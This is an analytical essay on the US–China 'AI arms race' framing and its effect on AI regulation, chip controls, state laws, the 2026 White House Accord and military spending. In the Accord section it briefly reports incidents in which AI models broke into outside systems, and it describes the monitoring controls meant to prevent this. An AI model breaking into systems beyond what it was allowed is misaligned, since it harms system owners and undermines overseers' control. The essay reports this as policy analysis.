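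The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that the case against regulation fails even if AI is a contest over national security. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the policy of dropping safety oversight to win that contest, and says the policy makes sense only if a lead lasts, regulation slows development appreciably, and winning adds more security than rushing removes.

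### Do leads last?

Abiri's main evidence is how quickly Chinese models caught up. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MATH, a test of mathematical problem-solving, the gap fell from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6 in a year. Meanwhile the United States had roughly ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion.

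He attributes this to how easily the technology spreads. Running a model became about 280 times cheaper between late 2022 and late 2024, developers released about two-thirds of the foundation models of 2023 openly, and researchers take their know-how with them when they change jobs. Being second is also cheaper because the leader has already shown what works.

Newer measurements show a gap of several months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI found a longer gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

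The best reply is that the gap would be wider if the United States protected it properly. Chris McGuire, who worked on the chip controls under Biden, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* the administration's theory that more computing power makes better models, so whoever controls the best chips should pull away as models grow. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls raised the cost and uncertainty of AI development in China. Trump has since allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China under conditions, and the China specialist Matt Sheehan says in PolitiFact's *Trump says the US leads China by a lot in AI* that this "erodes some of the U.S. advantage". All of this may be right, and it supports controls on chips, but it gives no reason to drop safety tests at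 home.

Another reply is that a short lead may be enough. Testifying to a House committee in June 2025, Beall (2025) distinguished two races with China, one for commercial dominance and one for superintelligence. A commercial lead of three months is worth three months of extra sales. But if AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly, the first country to reach that point might stay ahead permanently, and we could infer little about what happens then from the steady convergence of the past few years. Abiri concedes that the sacrifice could be rational if even a year's superiority brought decisive benefits.

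So he has not refuted the belief in a decisive finish line, which benchmark scores alone could not do, but he has weakened the safety argument for racing. A country three months ahead that needs four months to make a system safe will finish one month behind. A shorter lead leaves less time for safety work, and a decisive finish line makes it harder to use any of that time.

### How much do rules slow development?

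The claim that regulation and speed are compatible is Abiri's weakest. Much of his evidence comes from outside AI, and some of it is not about regulation. IBM reports that data-provenance standards cut the time it needed to clear outside data by 58 per cent, but it was describing its own data-governance programme. Britain's financial regulator shortened approval times by 40 per cent for firms in its "sandbox", where they can test products under supervision. The sandbox makes existing rules easier to get through, so it is little evidence about the effect of adding new ones. Abiri also offers an investor survey as early evidence on AI regulation, but the investors said that clear rules would help the market for digital assets, a term that usually means cryptocurrencies.

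His example from medicine is better, but it supports both sides of the argument. The American drug regulator's median review time fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress introduced user fees and later reforms, so a well-funded regulator can work much faster. But a 9.9-month wait would still be more than long enough to erase a three-month lead.

Sacks thought it obvious that China would not restrain its own companies, yet since July 2023 the Chinese government has required security assessments and content reviews before companies release generative AI to the public. Abiri uses these requirements to show that American companies are not racing an unregulated rival. He also reports that the assessment delayed Baidu's ERNIE-Bot by roughly six months, which is evidence that rules can slow a company down. Once the paperwork was standardised, most leading Chinese models cleared the process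 within weeks.

That range, from weeks to half a year, suggests that the delay depends on the rule. A company can publish a safety report or run many tests while development continues, which takes money and staff but little time. Having to wait for a licence delays the release directly. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute made a similar point about the order that Trump shelved in May. She said in The Star's *Trump scraps signing AI executive order to keep ‘lead’ over China* (2026) that the reviews "probably won't slow leading US labs much" if they stayed light and kept to national security risks.

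The companies' strongest complaint is about duplication. Reporting separately to fifty states could take a great deal of work for little extra safety, and small firms would suffer most. Abiri acknowledges a similar problem in banking, where the Dodd-Frank Act raised costs by more than $50 billion a year and weighed most heavily on small banks. But duplication is a reason to have one federal rule instead of fifty state ones, not to go without rules altogether.

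### Does speed bring security?

Abiri thinks that dropping safeguards makes a country less secure at every stage. In the near term, it makes cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation easier. Later, models could help groups with modest resources make biological weapons, and eventually competing states may deploy AGI systems that nobody can control. A country that wins the race still faces all of these dangers, including from its own companies' products.

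Supporters of racing can answer that the same dangers will come from the rival's models, which domestic rules don't cover. They can also argue that even a brief lead is useful in cybersecurity. If American models are six months ahead at finding software flaws, American security teams have six months to repair the flaws before attackers with weaker models find them. This seems right, but the teams get that time only if the company gives them the model before selling it to everyone else, which means delaying the general release. The lead also disappears if a thief copies the model, so requiring laboratories to guard their systems would protect both safety and the lead. A government that wanted security from a race would therefore still need some regulation.

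It would also have to be willing to give up some of its lead. This was partly tested in September 2026, when the heads of leading American laboratories asked for time for safety measures to catch up and President Trump believed that the United States was ahead. In the best version of the argument, the purpose of a lead is to provide that time, but Trump treated the lead as something to preserve. He may have thought the danger was small or the lead too short to risk. But if every lead is considered too valuable to give up, racing does not provide time for safety.

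The remaining claim is that restraint by one side changes nothing. The executives asked for a coordinated slowdown, and the Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) notes that limits on AI development would need China's cooperation, which is awkward for companies that also want to deny China chips. Some analysts doubt that China would keep racing if the United States slowed down. The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, calls the belief that it would "complete BS". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the race narrative takes hold. China's 2023 rules show that it will restrain its companies for its own reasons, but they do not show that it would slow down in response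 to a US slowdown.

There is slight evidence that American policy affects the Chinese debate. The White House released its Action Plan in July 2025, around the time of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

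## How far has the framing changed policy?

Politicians have cited the race with China in defence of so many decisions that the citation alone is weak evidence that the race influenced them. Some politicians acted because they feared falling behind. Others already wanted the same policy for party or business reasons and used the race as a better argument for it. The difference is whether they would have made the same decision if nobody had believed in a race. Nobody can know that for certain, but it helps to check whether officials mentioned the race when they decided, and whether another motive would have been enough on its own.

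### The chip controls of 2022

The framing probably had its largest effect on a decision that added regulation. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred companies from selling the most advanced AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, to China without a licence. Its officials pointed to China's use of such chips in weapons design and surveillance. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason. He said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible".

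That follows the logic of a race because it makes the size of the lead a goal in itself. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* quotes the historian Chris Miller, who thinks "the real cause" of the controls was the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI.

Someone with no interest in the AI race could also have favoured a countrywide ban. Washington had restricted sales to particular Chinese military laboratories for years, and officials doubted that they could keep chips sold to civilian firms from reaching the military. But that doubt doesn't explain why Sullivan gave up the old aim of staying only a couple of generations ahead, so the race probably made the controls broader than they would otherwise have been.

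The second Trump administration has drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same idea. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, who described a race between two "AI stacks", meaning the chips and models that run together. He wanted American models on American hardware to do as much of the world's AI computing as possible. On this view, selling chips abroad can be a gain, even though selling them to China was considered a loss in 2022.

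Whether a government that believes in an AI race should sell chips to a rival depends on how it expects AI to progress. If AI is accelerating towards superintelligence, the rival will find the leader's technology hard to imitate quickly, and denying it chips could be decisive. If progress is levelling off, the case for selling is stronger. Officials' belief in the race is therefore not enough to predict whether they will sell.

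### The repeal of Biden's order

Party politics is enough to explain why Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump had promised in 2023 to revoke it, and Republicans complained in their 2024 platform that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. When he revoked it on 20 January 2025, he also revoked dozens of Biden's other orders, most of which had nothing to do with technology.

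The timing also counts against the race as a cause of the repeal. American markets and politicians reacted to DeepSeek's R1 only in the following week, after the repeal. The race became prominent in the justification afterwards. Three days after the repeal, Trump signed a second order directing officials to change policies that might hold back AI. Abiri notes that he presented safeguards as threats to "American technological leadership".

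The Action Plan followed in July. The U.S. federal government's *Winning the Race* (2025) mostly assigns tasks to federal agencies, and many of them, such as faster permits for data centres, are things a pro-business administration would want anyway. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank that takes a hard line on China, complains that the plan mentions China only twice and lacks any geopolitical perspective. This criticism suggests that the race mattered less to the plan's contents than to its title.

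### The ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. As Abiri recounts, supporters warned that without the ban the United States would lose the AI arms race to China, a claim that was central to their case. The ban went much further than anything in Trump's January orders.

The Senate removed the ban on state AI laws on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. That margin exaggerates the opposition, since a compromise had collapsed hours earlier and even Ted Cruz, the ban's main sponsor in the Senate, then voted to remove it. But the compromise had collapsed because too many Republicans objected. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices, and Republican governors didn't want to lose their powers. Senators could accept that there was a race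 with China and still oppose the ban because they cared more about something else, and the race argument was no reason to think that Tennessee's law was holding America back.

Supporters tried again that autumn but failed to attach a similar ban to the annual defence bill. In December 2025 Trump used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and to threaten some states' broadband funding. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so this was weaker than the ban Congress had refused to pass.

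By June 2026 the debate had moved towards a federal law. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and a rival blueprint that OpenAI published in the same week. OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. OpenAI wanted a single set of rules both in this proposal and in its 2025 complaint to the White House, although the proposal sounds like a reversal of the complaint. That aim seems a better guide to its position than the race does.

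### California's two bills

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the bill on safety testing, on 29 September 2024. The bill's opponents had warned that it would help China, but Newsom's veto message did not mention China. He objected that the bill covered models according to their cost and size, when smaller models could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The industry pays so much tax in California that a governor has reason to listen to it regardless of his views on China.

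Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Chinese models had improved greatly by then, so if fear of China had caused the veto, he should have found it harder to sign a safety law in 2025 than in 2024.

SB 53 required less of developers than SB 1047. It relied on disclosure, while SB 1047 would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. The race argument may have helped to make SB 53 lighter, since its drafters knew the objections to the first bill. But companies' ordinary dislike of liability and cost would have pushed the drafters the same way.

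### Beijing and Brussels

In April 2023 China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI that companies could hardly have obeyed. A model's output had to be true and accurate, and if it included forbidden content, the developer had three months to retrain the model to prevent a repeat. In the final text, published in July, the regulator instead asked companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and it dropped the three-month deadline. It also exempted research and any system that a company did not offer to the public.

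The change on accuracy can be explained without reference to a race, because nobody knew how to build a chatbot that never says anything false. The research exemption, however, was a choice, since the government could have regulated laboratories. By July several economic and technology ministries had joined the regulator in issuing the rules, and they added language about giving development and security equal weight. A wish to catch up is a plausible motive, since ChatGPT had shown how far ahead American companies were, but so is concern about the weak Chinese economy that year.

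In *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, Sheehan (2026) points out that Chinese AI companies took off after Beijing regulated AI. This is a good counterexample to the claim that regulation always makes a country lose the race. But the companies did so under the softened rules, so their success does not show how the April draft would have affected them.

The EU has postponed most of the duties that its AI Act imposes on high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants. These duties would have applied from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force six days earlier. It moved them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

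European officials had been talking about competition. Abiri cites the European Commission's action plan of April 2025, which committed the EU to becoming "a global leader in Artificial Intelligence". But the Commission also had sufficient reason for delay because the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready. The sixteen-month delay for the main group of duties is about what one would expect if the standards were the problem. The law that delayed these duties also banned apps that create fake nude images of people. Lawmakers who thought every rule was a handicap would not have added this ban, although it costs Europe's serious AI companies almost nothing.

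Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* discusses the European delay alongside two American executive actions from the same summer, and describes the American approach as voluntary, security-focused and "adoption-first". The security focus has surprised the industry most.

### Control in the name of security

If AI determines which country dominates the others, a government has equally good reason to remove obstacles for its companies and to control them, just as no government lets a private firm sell nuclear weapons to whoever wants them. The chip controls were an early example of such control, and in 2026 the United States began to apply similar thinking to AI models.

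Trump shelved an order on vetting powerful models in May but signed one on 2 June, so the fear of falling behind delayed it by a few weeks at most. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes the signed order as a voluntary framework for assessing frontier models' abilities in cyberattack and defence. On 5 June Trump told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, in a memorandum that replaced one Biden issued in 2024.

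Under the order, companies were to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, but the order expressly created no licensing requirement. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats all this as licensing in practice. That view is hard to dispute, because a company that has seen the government force a competitor's products off the market will think carefully before declining a voluntary request.

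A new framework followed in August, after OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House. It was also voluntary, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration did not publish it.

Any government, even one without a rival, would worry about models that can break into computer networks. That concern alone could explain the June order, but the arms-race framing influenced how the government acted. Export controls exist to keep technology away from foreigners, and officials could use them against an American company's own release because they already regarded its models as strategic goods. Ordinary product safety law would have required published standards and given the company a way to show that it had met them.

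The arms-race framing weakens the case for rules that slow development and protect people rather than the state, such as privacy law or rules on fair hiring, but it strengthens the case for rules about who may have the technology. People who cited the race in 2024 to argue for less government got less regulation in one area but rather more in another.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term that he now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The text is barely longer than a page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks for:

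1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and in use. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
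4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all the others.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. On paper, the accord resembles a bank's risk management and is more detailed than many voluntary pledges, but a bank's auditors are backed by a regulator. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of any consequence for a company that breaks it. Even SB 53, a light law, has fines. Companies apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps.

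Safety failures and public concern led to the accord, not the race. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) presents it as Washington's response to an alarming run of incidents in which models from several of the signatories had broken into outside systems. The White House was also under pressure to calm a public that was worried about AI and increasingly hostile to data centres.

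The race is a better explanation of why Trump did so little. On the day of the signing he promised never to "stifle" the technology, added that "we're leading by a lot", and said that the contest with China would have a winner and no second place. He may also dislike regulation, and the companies preferred to police themselves, so a president without a rival in mind might not have demanded more. Still, this is one of the few cases where an official gave the race as his reason on the day he made the decision.

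The signatories disagree about what the text means. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks, who had opposed a government-led slowdown, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility". The text is consistent with both readings, since it states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

Trump gave the follow-up to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the task force had to reconcile "fiercely divided" factions, so the idea of a race had not settled the argument even within the Cabinet. In October the task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

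The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. Each company has since agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to hold a first board review by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every December deadline without completing an audit or putting technical controls in place.

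### What the public thinks

Politicians who invoke the race might be following their voters or trying to lead them. The best test of whether the message sways voters would be to show it to half of a random sample and then ask everyone about the same safety law. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran a similar experiment in 2018 with 2,000 Americans. Some read about the benefits of an American lead in military AI, and others read about the risk that a race would end in war. Zhang and Dafoe then asked about military investment and cooperation with China, which respondents tended not to see as alternatives, but they did not ask about regulating companies.

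The largest recent study measures what people want from AI regulation but does not test the race message. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each respondent compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether the government or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. This let the researchers measure how much each feature affected people's choices.

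Safety mattered most to respondents, who were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first (roughly 56 per cent against 44). That gap was about four times as large as the gaps on the other two questions, and it was much the same for AI in workplaces, policing and war. The United States had one of the widest gaps. In China the gap was in the same direction but too small to be statistically significant.

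American policy since 2025 has therefore moved away from what Americans say they want, which makes it unlikely that politicians adopted the race framing to please them. But respondents were choosing between safety and innovation in general, and nobody told them that choosing safety might mean losing to China. Some would surely have answered differently if they had been told, but the study doesn't show how many.

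One result does hint at rivalry. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules to national ones, while people in China preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg connect this to the leading position of China and the United States in AI. They may be right, but the two countries are unusual in many other ways, and two cases are very few to generalise from.

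American officials outside Washington have also become more supportive of regulating AI. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 elected county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and again in 2023. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent, and among Republicans from 43 to 68 per cent. Between the two surveys, Washington introduced the chip controls and began to treat AI as a contest with China. ChatGPT was also released in that period, and Hatz and colleagues consider it the likelier cause of the rise.

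## Are the United States and China in an AI arms race?

Whether the United States and China are in an AI arms race depends partly on what the term means, a question Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, raised in the title of a 2019 law journal article, *What is an 'Artificial Intelligence Arms Race' Anyway?* On the usual definition, rivals are in an arms race if they are building up military strength unusually fast and largely in response to each other. AI competition could meet only part of that definition, and the evidence is very different for drones, chatbots and AGI. The two governments' policies prove little either way, because governments can respond to a race that is not happening.

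### Counting the weapons

Most uses of AI are probably not military, as Mecklin noted in *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution* (2019), and CEPA adds that the leading companies are not building weapons. But Palantir supplies language models to armed forces and has won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion. Because a company can do both civilian and military work, an arms race should be measured by what armed forces buy and use, not by everything their suppliers produce.

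Scharre had a strong case on spending when he wrote *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* in 2021. Bloomberg Government had estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met Wallace's other conditions, since they are roughly comparable powers whose defence policies depend heavily on each other, but he thought the spending was far too low to qualify. Including private investment would make the total much larger, but "arms" would then be a much less accurate description. Scharre held the same view in late 2025, when he told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that AI made up about 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget and that this was not an arms race or "even a priority".

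One weakness in this argument is that Scharre's figures measure the size of spending, while Wallace's test concerns its growth. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024 (it must define AI more narrowly than Bloomberg did). That is about 31 per cent a year before inflation, three times Wallace's threshold. But Wallace had good reason to measure whole military budgets, because spending on almost any new technology grows very quickly when it starts from almost nothing. An extra $1 billion over three years adds very little to a budget of more than $700 billion.

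The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 is harder to dismiss as evidence of an arms race. In April 2026 it asked for $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and the supply of forces under attack, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). A year earlier it had sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. Funding for one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, would have risen from $225.9 million to as much as $54.6 billion. Many drones still have a human pilot and use little AI, but autonomy is the part of military AI closest to being a weapon.

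Part of this increase is presumably money that the same programmes would have received under other headings. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request "consolidates and expands" oversight of all unmanned systems.

A larger part of the money may never arrive. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that only $1 billion of the group's money was in the regular budget. Most of the rest depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by a simple majority. *‘A terrible risk’: Senate appropriators dim prospects of another defense reconciliation bill* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the senators who write the defence budget were already doubtful in June. In November Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said that Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*).

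*Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its bill, lists $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them. That is less than a tenth of the more than $70 billion the Pentagon wanted, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same things. The summary lists another $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group, more than thirteen times what the group received for 2026.

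Wallace's own measure, total military spending, gives a mixed result. The Pentagon's request would have raised its general funding by 22.6 per cent, which is within the range he associated with arms races even after inflation. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* calls the committee's version the largest discretionary defence budget in American history in real terms, although at 3.22 per cent of GDP it is well below the Cold War average. A race needs at least two countries, however, and the 7.2 per cent increase China announced in its defence budget for 2025 is above Wallace's normal rate but below his threshold. China's official budget omits some military spending and gives no figure for AI, so outsiders cannot say how fast its military spending on AI is growing.

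### Who is reacting to whom?

Even very fast growth is an arms race only if the rivalry is causing it, and some evidence suggests it is. Under Biden, the Pentagon began Replicator, a programme to buy thousands of drones cheap enough to lose, particularly for use in the Pacific, where the obvious opponent is China. The autonomous warfare group has since absorbed Replicator.

The Pentagon is also reorganising around such weapons. In September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new command for drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

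However, officials explained the 2027 request by pointing to Ukraine. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney told reporters that drones now evolve in weeks, while defence production normally takes years, and that the United States needed to learn from Ukraine how to use them cheaply and in large numbers. The Senate committee named four adversaries, China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and was also worried about munitions stocks, which American operations in 2026 had shown to be low. Copying a technique from another country's war is a form of modernisation, which Wallace distinguished from an arms race.

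Scharre says Xi has told the armed forces to be ready to take Taiwan by 2027. China would want that ability whatever the United States did with AI, though American plans to defend the island presumably affect what China buys. Scharre also finds the Chinese officers he meets fairly sceptical about AI and keen to keep people supervising the machines. That does not sound like an army abandoning caution to catch up, but what officers tell an American analyst deserves limited weight.

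The term "arms race" fits better in a looser sense. Biologists use it when predators and prey evolve sharper claws, thicker armour or faster legs in response to each other. Scharre thinks that armed forces could fall into a similar "arms race in speed". Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, asked what the United States should do if its competitors handed decisions to machines that made them faster, even if they made them badly. Each side could keep automating in response to the other without spending unusual amounts, so Wallace's test would not detect the race.

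Scharre calls the present contest an "adoption competition". He argues that both countries' armed forces have access to roughly the same AI, but that the American military is at least five years behind the commercial frontier in using it. A laboratory lead of six to twelve months would therefore make no difference on the battlefield.

If he is right, a law that delayed a new model by three months would hardly affect the military balance. The lag may shrink, since a Pentagon memorandum of January 2026 ordered faster adoption. In cyberattack, the model is close to being the weapon itself, so a few months could matter. But for drones and ships, slow procurement probably hinders the military much more than any American safety law does.

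### Is China racing to AGI?

The United States and China are racing to AGI only if both want to reach it first, and China's published plans suggest that its leaders have other goals. Their most comprehensive national strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. According to Transformer, the initiative aims to spread AI through existing industries, mainly to boost the economy and cope with demographic change. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, the government promised only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Even this may be a weaker commitment than it sounds in English, because the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The country's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity.

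Published plans are fairly weak evidence, since a government that intended to dominate the world with AGI would have good reasons to keep that secret. Computing power is better evidence because it is expensive and hard to hide. The Chinese government has made no concerted effort to centralise it, which a serious state-led attempt at AGI would probably require. Chinese developers also have far less money than American ones. Zhipu AI raised around $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

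*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that the AI race also lacks, so far, the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. It quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), in which he concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

The low spending may also be a result of American export controls, which have kept many of the best chips out of China. A company that cannot buy enough chips cannot base its strategy on having the most. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that spreading AI through industry suits a country with fewer advanced chips, less capital and strong manufacturing. The spending alone therefore doesn't show whether China is unwilling to race or unable to.

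Some Chinese scientists also disagree with Silicon Valley about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, argue that true AGI must have a body and act in the physical world. If they are right, China's robot factories might matter more than its data centres, and American analysts who count only chips could misjudge the country's progress.

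The evidence that China is racing mostly concerns companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and by Raschka's calculation the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that an unnamed American official called distillation the main reason the gap was narrowing. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

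If the official is right, the gap is weak evidence of a race to AGI. A company that trains on its rival's answers can stay close behind at low cost, but its progress depends on the rival's, and it will struggle to overtake the rival this way. If the people close to the developers are right, Chinese companies are stronger in their own right and could perhaps take the lead. Neither account shows that Beijing has made AGI a national goal.

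The American government's commitment to a race to AGI is uneven too. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. But Krishnan, the White House adviser who wants American chips and models to run the world's AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats the decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China as a sign that Washington is not consistently racing. The people most plainly racing to AGI run companies, most of them American, and many of their closest rivals are nearby in California.

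### Believing in a race

Belief in a race could still produce one. In a 2018 conference paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh separated the dangers of race rhetoric from the dangers of an actual race. The rhetoric can do harm even if nobody is racing, because people who see each other as opponents find it harder to discuss shared risks or agree on rules. An actual race adds the temptation to cut corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict.

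This distinction affects what governments should do. Two states that are really racing may need an agreement with inspections and penalties, but if each wrongly believes the other is racing, they may mainly need better information, which is much cheaper. The United States made an expensive mistake of this sort in the late 1950s, when it overestimated the Soviet missile force.

A false belief in an arms race could become true in the way Arbel and Tokson describe, with each side's response seeming to confirm the other's fear. For example, Chinese officials may have wanted AI mainly for their factories, but American chip controls could lead them to treat advanced models as a matter of national survival. In a Foreign Affairs article excerpted by CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, Scharre warned that the perception of a race was more dangerous for each country than falling behind, because it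 would lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems.

*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026) brings together critics of the metaphor from several fields, including the historian of war Lawrence Freedman and the former Japanese foreign minister Kono Taro. Verity Harding, who leads the Cambridge project behind the anthology and formerly headed global policy at DeepMind, calls the framing "a self-fulfilling prophecy". She argues that leaders who believe in a finish line without knowing where it is will follow one rule: "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up". She prefers to compare AI with the space race because diplomacy brought that rivalry under rules, whereas the White House used the same comparison in its Action Plan as a reason to win.

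Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* also reports the economist Diane Coyle's concern about "middle powers". She thinks that if these countries accept the arms-race metaphor, their interest in having their own AI starts to look like a choice between Washington and Beijing. The metaphor would do this harm even if the United States and China never raced.

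The self-fulfilling prophecy is plausible, but the evidence so far is mixed. When China published its five-year plan, American chip controls were more than three years old and the Action Plan had been out for eight months. If American talk and restrictions were pushing Beijing into a race for AGI, one might expect the plan to do more than promise to "explore" it. But the AI+ Initiative had not mentioned AGI at all, so even this cautious wording could be a small step towards a race. If the prophecy does fulfil itself, both governments will have good reason to believe in the race, and critics of the framing will not be able to end it just by asking them to change their language.

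### Talks between the two governments

American and Chinese officials have begun to discuss AI. According to Transformer, the Wall Street Journal reported in spring 2026 that the two countries were considering official talks, led by Bessent. Yet at about the same time, Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard. Reuters reports that in talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. Trump and Xi agreed on an AI safety channel in September.

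The talks between the United States and China on AI are weak evidence against an arms race, because the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated during much of theirs. The talks could still reduce the danger, since a government that would rather not race could use them to convince its rival of that. Exchanging warnings about accidents would help both countries without weakening either one's position. Limits on what companies may build would be much harder to agree on, because each government would want to check that the other was complying.

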